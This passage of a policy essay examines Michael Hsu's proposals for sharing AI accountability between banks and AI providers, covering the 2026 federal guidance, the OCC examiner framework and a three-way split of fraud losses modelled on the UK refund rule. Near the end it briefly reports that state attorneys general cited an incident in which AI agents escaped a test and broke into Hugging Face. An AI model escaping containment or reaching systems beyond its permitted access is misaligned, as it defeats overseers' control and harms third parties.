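The first responses to Hsu's proposal came from business advisers and were favorable. Radical Compliance's *An Accountability Model for AI* said he had identified the main problem for businesses trying to adopt AI, the lack of trust and accountability. Deloitte (2024) advised banks to consider joining forums such as the NIST consortium, and expected coordination to be important in developing standards, "including a potential shared responsibility framework". Neither shows that an AI provider was willing to accept new duties.

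The Treasury opened a public consultation on AI in financial services on the day of Hsu's talk and published a report on the responses in December 2024. The report recommended clearer expectations from supervisors and further work on gaps in the existing rules. It did not set out how banks and AI providers should divide duties.

Bank groups have since put more effort into changing the rules on how banks oversee suppliers. The Consumer Bankers Association and three other groups issued recommendations in May 2026, after a roundtable earlier that month. ICBA's *Financial Services Industry Outlines Proposed Third-Party Risk Management Reforms* (2026) says that suppliers of generative AI and cloud services took part alongside banks. The roundtable included many of the parties Hsu wanted to bring together. But the groups then proposed reforms to how banks manage third-party risk, and addressed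 them to the federal banking agencies.

### Hsu's essay on category errors

In a September 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre, Hsu warned of a different problem, category errors, in which banks and regulators misclassify a risk and overlook what makes it dangerous. Before 2008, for example, investors treated all AAA-rated securities as low risk, whether they were corporate debt or complex products built from mortgages.

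Banks can easily make this mistake with AI because they manage models, software and outside services under three separate systems. One team validates models' calculations, another controls how the bank develops and changes its software, and a third checks suppliers. Hsu asked which system should cover ChatGPT, since it calculates its output like a model, carries out tasks like software and comes from an outside company like a service.

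If the provider of the chatbot that misstated a fee replaces its model in June, the bank's supplier team may see that the contract is unchanged, and its software team may see no change to the bank's own code. The model team may not hear about the replacement at all. The bank would then need to divide duties among its own staff before dividing them with the provider could help much.

Hsu described three ways for a bank to respond. It can fit AI into its existing systems, perhaps with a committee to coordinate them. It can start from each use of AI and combine the systems that apply. Or it can build a new system for AI alone. He did not choose between them because banks' use of AI varies so much and the technology keeps changing. His suggestion that a document-search system built by a bank might fall outside supplier checks is doubtful, because that would be true only if the bank also ran the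 model itself.

Hsu's essay has only two sentences on shared responsibility. He wrote that banks' reliance on outside AI companies resembles their reliance on cloud providers more than on conventional suppliers, and that adapting the cloud model "warrants consideration." He did not divide AI services into layers or name a body to adapt the model. He expected community banks to depend especially heavily on outside companies, and suggested identifying good supplier arrangements for them as a group so that the largest banks' practices would not become the standard for everyone.

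### The 2026 federal guidance

The agencies' new joint guidance avoids one of Hsu's category errors but leaves a gap in doing so. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the guidance on 17 April to replace the 2011 version. The guidance defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

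The guidance would therefore normally cover a model that estimates whether a credit card applicant will repay, even if the model used machine learning, but it would not cover a chatbot that runs on a language model. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say that a bank will not face supervisory criticism simply for departing from it.

Banks still have to manage their chatbots despite the exclusion. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that their general duties of risk management and governance still apply. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, also argues that the regulators weren't stepping back, and attributes the exclusion to how fast the technology is changing. Another opinion article there, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*,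 argues that bankers have been left to work out agentic AI for themselves. Both articles can be right, because a bank may have a clear duty to control its chatbot but little official help in deciding how.

The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, lists no such request.

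Examiners received guidance on AI before banks did. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that in September a group representing state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI. On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued its own framework for examiners, which covers generative and agentic AI. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, which calls the technology "super intelligence", following an executive order.

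The OCC tells examiners to judge a system by what could go wrong and how much authority it has, not by how advanced it is. A simple program that can send payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners should use the framework to supplement their existing work on models, technology and compliance, and should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Of Hsu's three approaches, this is closest to combining the existing systems around each use.

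The framework also addresses some of the problems that make AI services hard to compare with cloud services. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that banks may adapt their testing for outside models that change continuously, and may name an accountable executive and an owner for each use. Banks may also require approval at "meaningful lifecycle gates", much as Hsu proposed in 2024. Supplier risk is one of the framework's sixteen components. But the framework sets no enforceable requirements, and its questions are for banks. An examiner could use it to ask how a bank would notice that its provider had changed the model behind the chatbot, but it does not require the provider to tell the bank.

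## Who would enforce the division and pay for losses

The OCC cannot give orders to AI providers, so a division of duties would need another way to hold them to their part. It would also need a rule about who pays when a failure costs someone money, because a duty to fix a system does not by itself make a company liable for the loss. Hsu addressed both issues in a few sentences in June 2024. He had been more specific about payment two months earlier, in a speech on fairness in banking.

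### Contracts and lawsuits

Hsu accepted that contracts and lawsuits could solve the problem in theory. A company could negotiate a contract that makes its AI provider share the cost of bad outcomes. It could also sue the provider for negligence (failing to take reasonable care), product liability (selling a defective product) or strict liability (which applies even if the provider took reasonable care). But Hsu thought the history of networks, platforms and utilities "strongly suggests" that private lawsuits alone won't produce safe, competitive and fair outcomes. He cited a legal textbook for this history but gave no example from it.

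The chatbot that quoted a $15 fee instead of $45 suggests why he may be right. The customer loses $30, too little to sue over. Suppose 10,000 customers got the same answer and the bank refunded them all. The bank could try to recover the $300,000 from its provider, but it would have to prove that the model, not the fee list, was at fault, and the contract might cap the provider's liability well below that. Banks that struggled to get audit rights from cloud providers are unlikely to find AI providers much easier to negotiate with.

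Product liability law also may not cover a bank's losses from a faulty model, which would nearly always be purely economic. In The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*, Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that product liability in most of the United States covers physical injury to people and property, not purely economic losses.

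### FINRA, Nacha and the Clearing House

Hsu named two kinds of membership body that might enforce a division of duties. One was a self-regulatory organisation such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA writes conduct rules, which the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve, and examines its members. It can fine or expel them, and expulsion usually puts a firm out of business.

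FINRA's power depends on the law that requires brokerage firms to join it. No such law covers AI companies, so Congress would have to pass one, or the new body would have to rely on companies joining voluntarily. FINRA can question a brokerage firm about the AI it uses, but it has no more authority over the firm's AI provider than the OCC has over a bank's.

The other kind was a network that banks join to move money. Nacha writes the rules for the Automated Clearing House network, which carries most US payroll deposits and many bill payments. Banks agree to the rules by contract, and Nacha can fine them for violations. A bank that sends a request to take money from someone's account promises that the account holder authorised it, and generally bears the loss if they did not. The Clearing House, which large banks own, sets similar terms for the banks that use its payment systems.

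A company that supplies a bank's chatbot doesn't need access to either network, so neither could put pressure on it by threatening to cut off access. But a network could require its members to buy AI only from providers that accept certain duties, such as giving notice before they change a model. Thousands of banks making the same demand would have much more bargaining power than one small bank. This may be the most practical of Hsu's options because it needs no new law. It would still work through contracts, though, and competition law might limit how far rival banks can go in jointly refusing a supplier.

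### Splitting a $9,000 loss

Hsu's remaining option was to split reimbursement, as the UK does for authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. Suppose a caller uses AI to imitate a woman's voice and persuades her father to send $9,000 for an emergency. US law generally doesn't require his bank to refund the money because he made the payment himself, though it generally would protect him if a thief had made the payment without his permission.

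Under the UK rule, the father's bank would refund him and collect half the cost from the bank that received the money. In April 2024 Hsu suggested that the AI platform also pay when AI plays a role in the fraud. He called an equal three-way split "a good starting point for consideration".

| Who pays | UK rule | Hsu's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Father's bank | $4,500 | $3,000 |
| Receiving bank | $4,500 | $3,000 |
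| AI platform | $0 | $3,000 |
| Refund to the father | $9,000 | $9,000 |

The table ignores an excess of up to £100 that UK banks may deduct from a refund.

Hsu's split would give both banks a stronger reason to prevent fraud than present US law does, but a weaker one than the UK rule does. If a fraud check costing $4,000 were certain to prevent this $9,000 loss, either bank would save money by paying for it under the UK rule, because its share of the loss would be $4,500. Neither bank would save money by doing so under Hsu's split, because its share would be less than $4,000. Adding the third share is worthwhile only if the AI platform can prevent enough fraud to make up for the banks' weaker incentive.

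### Whether equal shares match capability

Hsu's principle of matching responsibility to capability supports equal shares only if all three companies are equally able to stop the fraud, and they rarely would be. The father's bank can see that he has never sent $9,000 to a stranger before. The receiving bank can see that the account was opened last week and that its owner withdraws money as soon as it arrives. The AI platform may see only a request to read a few sentences aloud in a particular voice.

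In the same speech, Hsu said that large banks can train fraud-detection models on their own data but community banks cannot. Most community banks rely on core processors, the companies that run their account systems, and he thought much of the solution lay with these companies. Yet under his split, a community bank would pay as much as a large one, and its core processor would pay nothing.

The case for equal shares is mainly practical. Nobody has to measure each company's ability to prevent each fraud, and the victim doesn't have to wait while the companies argue. Hsu also thought that fighting AI-driven fraud would probably take AI-driven defences, and that banks and AI companies were best placed to build them. But a small company that sells voice cloning may be unable to build fraud-detection systems for banks.

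### When the criminal is the AI provider's customer

In cloud computing, the bank chooses its provider, signs a contract and can ask for records after a failure. In the voice-cloning fraud, the criminal is the AI provider's customer. Neither bank has a contract with the provider, and they may not know which provider it was. A recording of the call to the father, if one exists, may not reveal which program produced the voice.

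The criminal may also have used an open-weight model on a private computer, in which case the developer couldn't have noticed the misuse or cut off access. Charging the developer $3,000 might encourage it to take more care before releasing its next model, but it couldn't do anything about copies that criminals already have. If no one can identify the platform, someone else must cover its share, and Hsu didn't specify who. The simplest solution would be to go back to charging each bank $4,500.

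Under that rule, each bank would save $1,500 by showing that AI played a role, but criminals use AI even for ordinary tasks such as correcting the grammar in an email. The rule could also penalise the more careful companies, because investigators would find it easiest to trace fraud to platforms that keep good records. A better version might charge a provider only if it ignored clear signs of misuse or lacked basic safeguards. In February 2024, as Hsu noted, the Federal Trade Commission proposed extending liability for AI-generated impersonation fraud to AI platforms, but it appears never to have finalised the proposal.

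### Results of the UK rule

The UK rule took effect in October 2024 and requires banks to refund up to £85,000 per claim. The regulator had originally planned a cap of £415,000, the figure Hsu gave. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities that pay through the UK's two main bank transfer systems. It excludes payments abroad and most payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. A bank can refuse a refund if the customer was not careful enough, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist.

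The official evaluation, Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), found the value of these scams was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses victims got back rose from 54% to 65%. Losses fell most at firms with the highest fraud rates before the rule, which supports Hsu's view that a company tries harder to prevent losses it has to pay for. But the rule applied to every firm at once, so the evaluators had no comparison group and could not measure how much of the fall the rule caused.

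The net benefit is less certain than the fall in fraud. Frontier Economics put payment firms' extra costs at £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a gain of £17 million to £29 million. Scams that send money abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, grew by £39 million a year over the same period. If the rule caused all of that growth, and scams not yet reported fell as much as reported ones, the result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. The evaluators still thought a gain was likely, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

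Official figures on refunds look better because they count only claims that qualify. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money they lost to qualifying scams between October 2024 and March 2026. Firms rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer had taken too little care.

UK Finance (2026), the banking industry's trade association, reports that losses to authorised push payment fraud rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports a further rise of 22% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. UK Finance includes international payments and larger businesses, and it counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas the evaluators counted it when the victim paid. A victim may take years to discover an investment fraud, so many of the claims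 banks closed in 2025 could be for scams that happened before the rule.

That explains much of the difference in 2025 but is less convincing for 2026. Cases rose 25% in the first half of the year, and about 69% of them were purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that never arrive. Victims of these scams usually find out quickly. The evaluation covers only the rule's first year, so the rule may have reduced fraud at first without stopping later growth.

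The British debate about adding a third payer has focused on the companies through which criminals reach their victims. In the first half of 2026, 58% of cases started on online platforms and 16% on telecommunications networks, and each group accounted for a third of the losses. UK Finance wants both industries to help fund fraud prevention. The consumer group Which? (2026) blames Meta and other technology companies for letting fraudsters operate on their platforms. By Hsu's principle, a platform that runs a scam advert may deserve a share of the loss more than the company whose model helped write the advert, because the platform can see and remove it.

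### Objections and support

Community bankers opposed Hsu's suggestion the next day. Independent Banker's *Hsu suggests banks should be liable for authorized transactions* (2024) reported that their trade group, the ICBA, would keep raising concerns about making banks repay customers for payments the customers had authorised. The group had earlier opposed unlimited liability for fraud on payment apps and urged policymakers to focus on the fraudsters. The prospect of an AI company paying a third does not seem to have persuaded the group, which is understandable, since a member bank would go from owing nothing to owing $3,000 in the example.

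The UK regulator has seen no sign that refunds make customers careless, which is a common worry. But Frontier Economics cites a survey in which only 24% of consumers knew about the refund policy, so customers could become less careful as more of them learn about it.

Consumer advocates have been more favourable to reimbursement. Hsu cited February 2024 Senate testimony by Carla Sanchez-Adams of the National Consumer Law Center when he called for a US debate about the UK model. In *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, Ramsey credits the UK rule with helping to cut losses. This support for making banks refund victims does not extend to Hsu's third share.

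Solowey's case against making AI providers pay concerns a different kind of wrongdoing, the use of AI tools to violate securities laws. He was criticising the FAIRR Act, a Senate bill that would make providers liable for such violations unless they had taken reasonable preventive steps. He argues that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. A brokerage firm with a compliance department can check its own use of AI more cheaply than a provider can guard against every possible violation. He also expects regulators and plaintiffs to pursue the provider because it has more money than the person who broke the law.

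His argument about cost is weaker for payment fraud. A brokerage firm that uses AI generally wants to obey the law, but a criminal who clones a voice does not, so making the user responsible prevents little. Someone else must then have the cheapest way to stop the fraud, and that could be a provider that asks for proof of consent before it copies a voice. The Regulatory Review article's point about money applies more strongly to payment fraud, because police may never find the criminal and the provider would be an obvious company to make pay for the losses.

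### Payments made by AI agents

By 2026 the debate had extended to AI agents that make payments for people. Suppose a customer tells an AI agent to pay a plumber $900 and it sends $9,000. In June 2026 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, asked Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, about unauthorised payments by agents. According to the institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026), she replied that regulators and Congress should consider what happens in such cases, and even "who is a consumer in that situation", but she did not propose an answer.

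US payment law makes this hard because liability depends on whether the customer authorised the transfer. The customer authorised $900 and gave the agent access to the account, but never agreed to $9,000. Under existing rules, a customer who gives another person account access can lose protection when that person takes too much, but it is unclear how this applies to software.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, takes the firmer position that a company that deploys an agent "owns that agent's actions, full stop". It expects courts to impose something close to strict liability. It also points to joint liability, under which every company in a faulty product's supply chain can be responsible for the harm. The two ideas are compatible if the customer can claim from the deployer, which can then seek a contribution from the model's developer. That would protect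 the customer well but leave the companies to argue about their shares, a dispute that fixed shares would avoid.

Hsu's three-way split might suit these payments better than the fraud he designed it for. Everyone would know which agent made the payment, its provider would have a contract with the bank or the customer, and records might show what went wrong. But the principle would apply differently from case to case. If the customer's own agent misread the instruction, its provider could do more to prevent a repeat than either bank. If the bank supplied the agent and set no limit on payments, the bank would have the simplest remedy, which is to set one.

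### Hsu's December 2024 speech and US law since

Two months before he left office, Hsu returned to fraud in *The Fraud Challenge* (Hsu, 2024) and relied on persuasion, asking everyone involved to go "above and beyond what is currently legally required". He compared fraud to litter, which builds up if each passer-by leaves it for someone else. He called on social media platforms, telecommunications companies, email hosts, the Postal Service and law enforcement to do more alongside banks. He did not mention AI providers or repeat the three-way split.

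This is hard to reconcile with his remarks in June. If contracts and lawsuits are too weak to change companies' behaviour, an appeal to do more than the law requires should be weaker still. His best example also involved legal pressure. Several UK banks had begun sharing information about scams with Meta, which removed 20,000 scam accounts in an early pilot. But UK banks were liable for such fraud, as Hsu noted, so they had a financial reason to seek Meta's help.

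Hsu hoped that FSOC would coordinate the agencies and make recommendations to Congress, but by late 2026 neither Congress nor the federal bank regulators had adopted his proposed division of responsibility. Seers reported for Reuters in June 2026 that the UK was still the only country to require refunds for authorised push payment fraud.

That September, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general wrote to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate to ask for much broader AI legislation, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). They warned that unchecked AI development could threaten the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security. Their main example came from outside banking: a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing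 AI models.

Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists what they wanted from any federal law:

- federal oversight of safety testing and standards
- government-led responses to incidents, with public findings
- experienced leaders who can make safety decisions without pressure to maximise profit
- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence
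- no override of state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce federal protections

None of these would set each company's share of a loss. The last would let a state attorney general act against an AI provider that broke a federal safety rule, but a bank that had refunded a defrauded customer would still have to rely on contracts and lawsuits to recover any of the money.
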